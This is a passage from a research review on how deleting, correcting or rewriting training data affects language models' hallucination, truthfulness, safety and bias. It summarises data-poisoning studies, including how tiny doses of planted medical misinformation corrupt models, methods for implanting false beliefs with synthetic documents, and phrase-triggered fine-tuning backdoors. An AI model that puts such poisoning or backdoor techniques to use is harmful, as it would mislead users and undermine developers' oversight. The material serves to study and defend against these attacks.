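The bridge in the earlier example opened in 1932, but seven in ten documents give the wrong year, 1923. The table shows how the probability of the right year would change if a model matched the frequencies in its data.

| Change to the corpus | Documents with 1932 | Documents with 1923 | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Delete six false documents | 3 | 1 | 75% |
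| Add 18 correct documents | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| Delete the three correct documents | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| Delete all ten documents | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

In this example, six deletions achieve as much as 18 corrections. But to delete false documents, a developer has to find them first, whereas adding corrections only requires knowing the right answer. Each deletion also removes the rest of the document. Corrections leave the false year in the corpus, which could be useful. Longpre and colleagues' models recognised abuse better when trained on some toxic text, and a model whose training data includes a myth may likewise be better at recognising it when a user repeats it.

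A model trained without any of the ten documents will still have read about other bridges and learned that a year usually follows "opened in". It will spread its probability over plausible years and produce one of them. Few web pages have "I don't know" at that point in a sentence, so pretraining gives such an answer very little probability.

### Why models guess

A plausible falsehood from a language model is often called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also proved that a base model that fits its training data well will make such errors even if every document in that data is true.

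The proof turns the language model into a classifier of valid and false statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Its test consists half of true statements, drawn as in the training data, and half of false ones chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues show that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ,

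where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the probability that they have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down. For birthdays, |*V*| / |*E*| is small too, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If the classifier can't tell true birthdays from false ones, the model must therefore often generate false ones.

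Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If many things in a sample have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate on birthdays is at least

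singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ.

With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, this floor is about 18%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a floor for models without prompts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 result no longer gives a useful floor once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible statements missing from it. A further assumption removes this limit.

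Filtering can raise the floor. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and a filter deletes half of them at random:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| People mentioned once | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| People mentioned twice | 1,500 | 375 |
| People mentioned many times | 300 (20 times each) | 300 (about 10 times each) |
| People no longer mentioned | – | 875 |
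| Singleton rate | 10% | 25% |

The 300 famous people still have multiple mentions, but many people who had two now have one or none. The singleton rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though the filter added no errors. Real filters delete selectively. One that removes pages about a particular subject, or in a particular style, would concentrate the losses among the facts on those pages. The theorem wouldn't strictly apply then, because it assumes that users ask about facts as often as the corpus mentions them.

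This floor applies only to base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and post-training can move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing.

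They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average. A developer who removes facts from the corpus needs such training more, because the model will face more questions it can't answer.

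### How little misinformation is enough

Kalai and colleagues' floor assumes a corpus without errors, but real corpora contain them, and a small number can matter. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus. The researchers planted misinformation about some medical concepts and used others as controls. Replacing only 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models performed as well as clean ones, so a developer might not notice the problem in ordinary testing.

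Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but this large body of scientific text evidently didn't protect the models. One reason may be that some subjects are rare even there. The paper's supplement lists terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure as the most frequent, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. If a drug had only 50 accurate articles about it, adding 50 false ones would make half of the articles false, whereas 50 false articles would be a tiny fraction of a million on depression.

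A truth filter would therefore have to be extremely thorough. If 0.1% of a corpus were medical misinformation, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave about 0.001% of the corpus as misinformation, the dose used in the experiment. The comparison is rough, because an attacker can repeat one consistent falsehood, while ordinary errors often contradict one another. Krestnikov's small models were much less affected by scattered errors than by consistent ones.

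The researchers propose checking the model's answers instead of changing its training data. Their algorithm compares the output with a knowledge graph, a database of fixed relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This can catch a falsehood whatever its source, but only on subjects that the database covers.

### Which implanted falsehoods survive questioning

If a developer adds documents to correct a model, the correction has to hold up when users argue with it or ask about its consequences. Experiments that implant falsehoods give an idea of how firmly new documents can change a model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that had already been through post-training. The method has three steps:

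1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model generates 40,000 varied documents that fit the description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Each is about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers train the model on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean behaving as if a claim is true, even when a question touches on it only indirectly. One false claim they tested was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

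They also told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained probes on a smaller model's internal activations to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. This test used 20 false claims, five of each kind.

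| Kind of false claim | Example | Under questioning | Could probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No, in all five cases |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | No, in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
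| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Yes |

The model was inconsistent about gravity. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Longer reasoning didn't help much. When Slocum and colleagues made another model, Qwen3-32B, reason at length about possible contradictions, it switched between the false and the true account in at most 10% of cases. The implanted claims were at least as firmly fixed in larger models as in smaller ones. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will identify which of its training documents are wrong, at least when the errors are plausible and the documents agree with one another.

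Instilling a claim typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which is small by the standards of pretraining. But these documents came at the very end of the model's training, and each set concerned a single claim. The same documents might have less effect if a developer scattered them through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

Falsehoods given only as instructions in the prompt were less durable. Models used them in many tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about some ten thousand invented facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. The model then treated new claims in that position as true in 86% of answers to simple questions, up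 from 9% before training. When users pushed back, however, it gave up these claims more readily than models trained on documents about those claims.

### Why a warning is not a correction

A developer could keep a false document and add a warning instead of deleting it. Slocum and colleagues tried this by starting every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could use the warning to identify the documents as untrustworthy, but it still learned their contents.

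Training the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true, did prevent it from learning the claims as facts. Without that instruction, the model no longer repeated them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned the claims as part of a role.

A web page that calls a story a hoax and then retells it at length could therefore still teach a model the hoax. Real fact-checks may do better because they usually also give the true account, whereas everything after the warning in these documents supported the falsehood. The safest correction is probably one that mostly states what is true, and it helps to do so in many different kinds of document. When Slocum and colleagues replaced varied documents with paraphrases of one text, the model still gave the implanted answer to direct questions but applied it less in related tasks. Crediting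 the claims to well-known institutions made no difference.

The new documents also need to agree with one another. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that training on false biology would suppress dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than filtering alone. They had a language model corrupt scientific papers, subtly in one version and drastically in another, and added the results to midtraining. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject they were meant to suppress. The researchers suspect that the false papers didn't form a coherent account because each was corrupted separately, and that the models still learned enough about biology from them to guess better in tests.

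Learning one falsehood can also affect a model's answers about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities were real or fictional, then compared the average probability of "real" for each group. Training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, although accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The training used 10,000 documents about one claim, so this is weak evidence about the effect of errors scattered thinly through a web corpus. It does suggest that developers should test a corrected model on more than the corrected facts.

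### How completely a filter can remove a subject

Nadkarni and colleagues' models retained many facts even without the documents that stated them most directly. O'Brien and colleagues tested a much broader removal, filtering out an entire subject from the start of training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered corpus. For two others, they used a blocklist to remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In midtraining, they removed every document the blocklist flagged for one of these two models, which was 9.36% of the midtraining documents. For the other, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them.

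Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model never saw the options together, and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their scores on the multiple-choice version also fell.

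The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on exam questions outside biology, common-sense questions and a reading comprehension test, so they lost no noticeable general ability. To test whether they could use facts from a prompt that were missing from their training data, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up facts that its developer had deleted from the training data. It could also look up deleted falsehoods, so filtering doesn't guarantee truthful answers if the model later reads unreliable pages.

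These models had no post-training as assistants, so the tests don't show what they would have told a user who asked about a deleted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* does, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Its classifier marks individual tokens instead of whole documents. In the sentence "My uncle grows roses and takes warfarin for his blood clots", it might mark only the words about the drug and the clots. The paper compares two ways of treating the marked tokens:

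- With loss masking, the model reads them as context, but the training program computes no penalty for them.
- With removal, a placeholder also takes their place, so the model never sees them.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's prediction error on medical text. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th of the computation used to train the model with token removal, and about one thirtieth of that used with document filtering. Nearly all of the token-filtered model's training was therefore wasted for predicting medical text, though this doesn't mean it knew only a 7,000th as much medicine. The gap widened with model size, so within this range larger models didn't make up for the missing text.

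On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but not in other subjects. When the researchers asked common health questions in ordinary language, token filtering reduced the correctness of the answers by a factor of at least ten. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but wrong, such as one that agreed that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The models still answered medical questions after a large amount of useful medical text was removed from their training data, but their answers would have been worse for a patient than the unfiltered model's.

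Further training can turn such guesses into refusals. After learning from examples to decline health questions, models trained with token removal declined new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model may easily recognise a whole missing subject by its unfamiliar vocabulary, but the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer who deletes only a few unwelcome facts from a subject would probably find it harder to teach the model what it doesn't know.

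O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for removing general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, a filter could remove a particular falsehood from a model, but it couldn't by itself make the model habitually answer accurately or admit ignorance, because such habits are general tendencies too.

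### Does training for truthfulness change political slant?

Developers can also encourage truthfulness in post-training by teaching the language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness, then tested their scores for political bias. The reward models tended to lean left. Existing open-source reward models trained on ordinary human preferences showed a similar bias, which was stronger in larger models.

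One possible reason is that the datasets contain true statements that left-leaning writers make more often, such as that human activity is warming the climate. A reward model that learned to score these highly might also score other left-leaning statements highly, including opinions that are neither true nor false. Another possible reason is that the true and false examples differ in style, and the true ones happen to be written more like left-leaning text.

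The reward model may instead have leaned left from the start. Reward models usually begin as pretrained language models, and the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined contained more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Researchers could check by training the same reward model again with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If it still leaned left, the truth of the statements couldn't be the cause. Training only on subjects far from politics, such as chemistry, would test whether the lean depends on politically charged facts. Even a lean that came from the labels would partly reflect the judgement of whoever decided which statements counted as true.

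## What does rewriting a document achieve that deleting it does not?

Rewriting a page can remove an insult or a dangerous suggestion while keeping the facts around it, which deletion would also remove. It can also add an explanation that the original lacked. In the main experiment on harmful web text, a model trained partly on rewritten pages resisted harmful requests better than one trained without those pages, though the evidence that rewriting preserves the facts is weaker.

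### From a flagged page to a new one

Suppose a crawl contains this forum post:

> Only idiots pay for the $40 parking permit. Half of Alder Street never has, and the inspectors only come on Tuesdays. CLICK HERE for more tips!

A toxicity filter might delete the post, and the price of the permit with it. A rewriting model might produce this instead:

> Some residents of Alder Street do not buy the $40 parking permit. Inspectors visit the street on Tuesdays, and drivers without a permit may be fined.

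The rewrite removes the insult and the advertisement and keeps the price. But it also changes "half" to "some", drops "only" from the claim that the inspectors come only on Tuesdays, and adds a warning about fines. The warning may well be true, but nothing in the post supports it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, built a pipeline that tries to limit such changes. It works roughly as follows:

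1. Score the text. A large language model rates sample passages of up to 1,024 tokens from 0 to 5 for how much in them is worth saving.
2. Choose what to do. The pipeline deletes passages that score below 2, keeps those that need no repair and cleans the rest. A smaller model learns to make these choices for the whole corpus. It deleted or kept about 35% of passages without further work.
3. Prompt the rewriting model. A typical prompt, printed in *KItCAT* (2026), tells the model to keep every fact, add none and stay close to the original length. Huang and colleagues add an instruction for each passage, such as which table to repair.
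4. Check the result. A large model compares the two versions for lost information and invented facts. If it finds any, the rewriting model tries again, up to five times.
5. Mix the new text with original text before training.

Huang and colleagues used the fourth step to prepare examples for the smaller model, not to check every passage in the finished corpus. Checks on a whole corpus can be much simpler. For example, the pipeline in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) discards rewritten documents that switch to another language or repeat themselves. These checks would catch garbled output but not the invented fine.

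### Rewriting for quality is already common

Developers already rewrite training data to improve its quality. WRAP, a method from 2024, has a language model rephrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia. Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip maker Nvidia, combines quality filters with rephrasing. ReWire, according to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), rewrites pages that a quality filter would otherwise discard. Huang and colleagues also cite Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example of rewriting that makes text more instructive.

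Rewritten text works best alongside original text. Huang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data. Text rewritten by ReWire raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 29.7% to 31.6%, but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, from 52.6% to 46.3%. They suggest that rewriting makes facts more explicit but removes some of the variety of ordinary prose. In smaller models, adding good original pages to the rewritten text raised the average score above that of models trained on unaltered data.

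Safety work on training data still often means deleting text. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the safety step for pretraining data consists of removing or redacting text.

### Turning harmful pages into explanations

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether rewriting could do more than improve quality. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), using the higher of two classifiers' scores so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then treated the pages differently depending on the score:

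- They kept pages with a score of 0.
- For scores of 1 to 3, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the page to explain its risks and context, in one of 12 formats such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- For scores of 4 and 5, a model turned the page into a conversation in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. A model then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

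One version also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the model would learn to predict the tag near such text. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Before post-training, the standard model complied with 44% of harmful requests, and the model with all the changes complied with 11%. Post-training that included refusals brought every model's rate close to zero. But the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the researchers trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, so they compared the parts of their method after this extra training. The table shows that comparison, along with accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz.

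| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model less safe, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model with no experience of toxic text is harder to correct. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the success rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with deletion, but only by 5.2 points compared with leaving the data alone. The whole method lowered it by 30.4 points compared with unaltered data, so rewriting accounts for about a sixth of the fall. Refusals contributed 8.5 points, moral lessons 5.1, and the tags and SafeBeam together 11.6.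 These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts, since refusals might have lowered the rate by a different amount without the rewritten pages.

It is also unclear why the rewritten pages helped. They explained why something was harmful, but they also restored subjects that the filter had removed and were written in a polished educational style. Training another model on neutral summaries of the same pages would help to separate these possible causes.

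In the BabyLM experiment, by contrast, deleting text reduced stereotypes more than rewriting it did. But the rewriting model in that experiment had to preserve each sentence's meaning, while Maini and colleagues told theirs to change how the page presented its subject.

Rewriting also changes the effect of a classifier's mistakes. When Maini and colleagues were choosing a classifier, one candidate gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". A filter would delete that article, whereas their method would turn it into a refusal, which could teach a model to refuse harmless questions about sunglasses. However, they found no increase in refusals when they tested the finished model on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

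### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini and colleagues used the altered data from the start of training. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, where some models got it only after 20% or 60% of training, the best time depended on how the model generated its answers:

- With ordinary generation, the base models that complied least with harmful requests were those that got the altered data after 20% or 60% of training. The same was true after post-training.
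- After further training on mathematics, a start at 20% worked best with ordinary generation.
- With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.
- Against prompts that a program had optimised to break through a model's refusals, a start at 20% or 60% was clearly better with SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference.

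Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts before safety examples can have a lasting effect. But models that started on the mixture earlier also saw more altered data, since it was in use for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens depending on when it began. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this data didn't consistently make models safer, so its quantity can't be the whole explanation. Their reply rules out the idea that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount, as there was when Li and colleagues varied the share of 4chan posts. Giving every model the same amount of altered data at different times would settle whether timing itself matters.

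The study also doesn't show when to introduce rewritten pages in particular, because they always arrived together with refusals.

### Do the facts survive?

The main argument for rewriting a document instead of deleting it is that rewriting keeps information, but one of Maini and colleagues' own examples shows that a rewrite can also lose a lot of it. The original text is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place, the year and the number of victims, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were connected to racism. This may teach a reader more about why lynching was wrong, but the part that the paper prints leaves out all four of those facts. It also describes people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

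TriviaQA scores don't show whether models lost such facts, because the quiz covers general knowledge and most of its answers probably appear on many harmless pages. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 33.0% when Maini and colleagues added the rewritten pages. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, it was 12.7% when training included the altered data from the start and 6.0% when it used only safe text. A better test would use facts found only on the flagged pages and compare models trained on the originals, on the rewritten versions and on neither.

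Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, came close to this with private information. They invented 10,000 companies, each with a public description, a current chief executive and a successor whose name was meant to be secret. They then trained small models on three versions of the records and asked them about both the public and the secret facts.

| Training data | Public facts recalled | Private facts recalled |
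|---|---|---|
| Original records | 32% | 26% |
| Names removed by a commercial privacy tool | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The companies were invented, so the models could only have learned these facts from the records. Rewriting preserved about three quarters of the models' recall of the public facts and none of their recall of the private ones. This is the clearest evidence here that rewriting can preserve information that a cruder method destroys. But the records were short and neatly labelled, and web pages rarely separate the facts to keep from the facts to remove so clearly.

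Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on toxic text. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board without the abuse. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations Gemini wrote from scratch. The researchers measured the toxicity of the text, not of a model trained on it.

The rewritten messages stayed about as varied as the originals. ROUGE-2, which measures repetition by counting the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share, averaged 0.0037 between original messages and 0.0038 between rewritten ones, but 0.012 between Gemini's own conversations. Starting from real messages therefore avoided much of the repetition found in text that a model makes up.

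The test of whether facts survived was less convincing. The same prompt had Gemini remove the abuse and turn facts from the messages into quiz questions. A smaller model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of a sample of the questions correctly, more than before this training. But a fact that Gemini overlooked could be missing from both the rewritten messages and the quiz. The test also didn't include a model trained on the original messages, so it doesn't show how much information was lost in rewriting.

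Other researchers compare the rewritten text directly with its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a model of about one billion parameters turn web documents into new forms, such as questions and answers. A classifier judged only 34.8% of the results faithful to their source. In 57.0% of the results, the answer was wrong or unsupported by the document. After they trained the model with rewards for good writing, usefulness and faithfulness, the faithful share rose to 96.1%.

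That second figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the same classifier supplied the reward for faithfulness and graded the results. A separate program checked how well the names of people, places and organisations in each result matched those in its source. The share of results with more than 80% agreement rose from 62% to 76%, a much smaller improvement. Larger rewriting models should make fewer mistakes to begin with, but the experiment shows that telling a small model to be faithful is not enough.

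For simple rephrasing, Yu and Xiong measured how similar the original and rewritten texts were in meaning. Such scores are good at detecting a change of subject but can miss a small change that matters. If a rewriting model changed a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1923, the two versions would still score as almost identical.

A model can gain knowledge overall from a corpus that misreports many of its sources, so test scores are no substitute for comparing rewritten passages with the originals. When Huang and colleagues had a language model make this comparison, ReWire's versions lost information and introduced errors more often than those from other methods. Yet models trained on ReWire's text did better on some knowledge tests, perhaps because the method has the rewriting model expand on the main points.

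### Rewriting planted text

A faithful rewriting model also preserves false claims. Graf and colleagues found that WRAP-style rephrasing almost entirely removed garbled text that an attacker had planted, but about two thirds of planted claims written in fluent prose survived. Rewriting is much better at removing content that depends on exact wording than content that depends on meaning.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used rewriting to protect fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, mainly against backdoors. These are planted examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt. A rewriting model rephrased every training example, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across four models and five kinds of attack, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Paraphrasing without the harmless examples lowered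 it to 41.0%.

Paraphrasing failed when the attack didn't depend on a phrase. In a second test, 2% of the training examples were openly harmful, and the undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Paraphrasing left the two Llama models no safer. When the rewriting model used the harmless examples as a guide, the four models complied with 26% to 35% of harmful requests, probably because it then changed what the training examples meant.

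Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean set of example conversations to see whether rewriting damaged useful data. Average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose slightly in all four models.

Unlike deletion, the method doesn't require anyone to work out which examples are harmful, because it rewrites all of them. But Halloran and Bhatt compared it only with other ways of rewriting, training and generating text, not with a filter that deletes suspicious examples, so their results don't show that rewriting is the better defence. The results also apply only to fine-tuning, where a developer might have thousands of examples to rewrite rather than billions of documents.

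### What it costs

In Halloran and Bhatt's timing test, rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. The added computation is a bigger problem in pretraining. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole dataset could take up to a third as much computation as training on it, because generating text takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. This assumes a rewriting model as large as the model being trained, and it seems to leave out reading the originals, which would add about as much again.

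Training a small model can take far less computation than rewriting its data. Huang and colleagues used about 824 × 10¹⁸ calculations to delete the worst passages from 40 billion tokens and rewrite the rest with a 4-billion-parameter model. By the rule above, training their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens took about 60 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Training their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens took about 1,260 × 10¹⁸ by the same rule, so rewriting would take roughly two thirds as much computation as training.

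Developers can spend less by reusing the rewritten corpus for later models, rewriting only the pages that need it, or using a smaller model to do the rewriting. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on private information, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10,000 examples outperformed the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Even selective rewriting takes much more computation than deletion. For Huang and colleagues' smallest model, deleting the worst passages from the training data raised the average score on 11 tests from 37.6% to 38.9%. Their full method, which also cleaned and rewrote passages, raised it to 40.0%. Deletion alone achieved about half of the improvement with 7% of the computation.

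## What does the rewriting model add to the text?

A rewriting model can preserve the facts on a page and still add something of its own. In the parking example, it added a warning about fines. A model that rewrites a whole corpus may make similar changes to millions of posts. Experiments have found that models trained on other models' text can lose rare information, treat men and women more unequally, and pick up preferences that no reader would notice in the text. But in most of these experiments, a model wrote the text from scratch, so the results apply only partly to rewriting.

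### Why one model's errors don't average out

Suppose 10,000 authors describe the same railway project, and each description is a little too kind or too harsh. If these errors are independent, centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 1 on some scale, the average of all the descriptions is typically off by only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Now suppose one model rewrites every description and makes each one kinder by 0.1. Someone comparing a single description with its rewrite probably wouldn't notice the change, but the average is now off by about 0.1, ten times as much as before.

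In general, if *n* authors make independent errors with a standard deviation of σ and the model adds a shift *b* to every text, the typical error of the average is

√(*b*² + σ²/*n*).

Adding more documents shrinks only the second term, which comes from the authors' own errors. With a million authors, that term would be 0.001, and the model's shift would still contribute 0.1. Krestnikov's small models showed the same contrast between scattered and consistent mistakes.

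Real authors aren't fully independent, because they copy from one another and share prejudices. This is why a corpus contains stereotypes. A rewriting model could reduce a shared error if its shift happened to go the other way. But the direction of the shift would then depend on one model and its instructions instead of on thousands of people who disagree.

### Gender gaps in synthetic biographies

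In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether training a model on its own text strengthens its stereotypes. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies by either continuing the first 30 tokens of each human-written one or imitating three examples. The researchers then trained it on these, had it write another set, and so on for five rounds. They trained a control model repeatedly on the human-written biographies instead.

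To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they took the percentage of men whose profession the model identified correctly and subtracted the percentage for women. If the model recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female ones, the difference for surgeons is 10 points. The equal-opportunity gap combines the differences *d* for all the professions as a root mean square:

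gap = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₈²) / 28).

Squaring the differences keeps an advantage for men in one profession from cancelling an advantage for women in another. Each table cell gives the gap in percentage points, then the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Rounds after the first training on human text | Human biographies | Continued from human openings | Written from three examples |
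|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

With synthetic text, the gap grew in the first round, when MMLU had hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues call this fairness collapse and suggest it could serve as an early warning. With human text, the gap stayed roughly between 11 and 13 points. MMLU fell almost as far with human biographies as with continued ones, so most of that decline probably came from training only on short biographies rather than from the synthetic text.

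The results for some professions changed a great deal. The model recognised male nurses 8.8 points less often than female nurses after the first training on human text, and 42.8 points less often after five rounds on continued biographies.

The gap for biographies written from three examples rose and then fell back. The fall probably wasn't a recovery, because a gap can also shrink when a model makes more mistakes about everyone. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers, and it had become worse at identifying professions.

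One possible cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it writes. Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9 for the continued biographies, and any value below 1 makes likely words more likely. If a model gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20%, the odds are 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.9 raises the odds to 4^(1/0.9), or about 4.7 to 1, so "she" appears 82% of the time. If each model learned the new frequency exactly, 80% would become 91% after five rounds.

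A single round may be enough to widen the gap. In another version of the experiment, each round started again from the same earlier model, and one round on continued biographies raised the gap to 17.5 points. This is closer to what a developer does when rewriting a corpus once.

Still, the evidence is thin. It comes from one small model, and the tables have no error bars. The share of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs did not rise steadily, and with continued biographies it ended slightly lower than it began. This model also wrote about half of each continued biography, which gave it more freedom than a rewriting model has.

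### Does training on model text lead to collapse?

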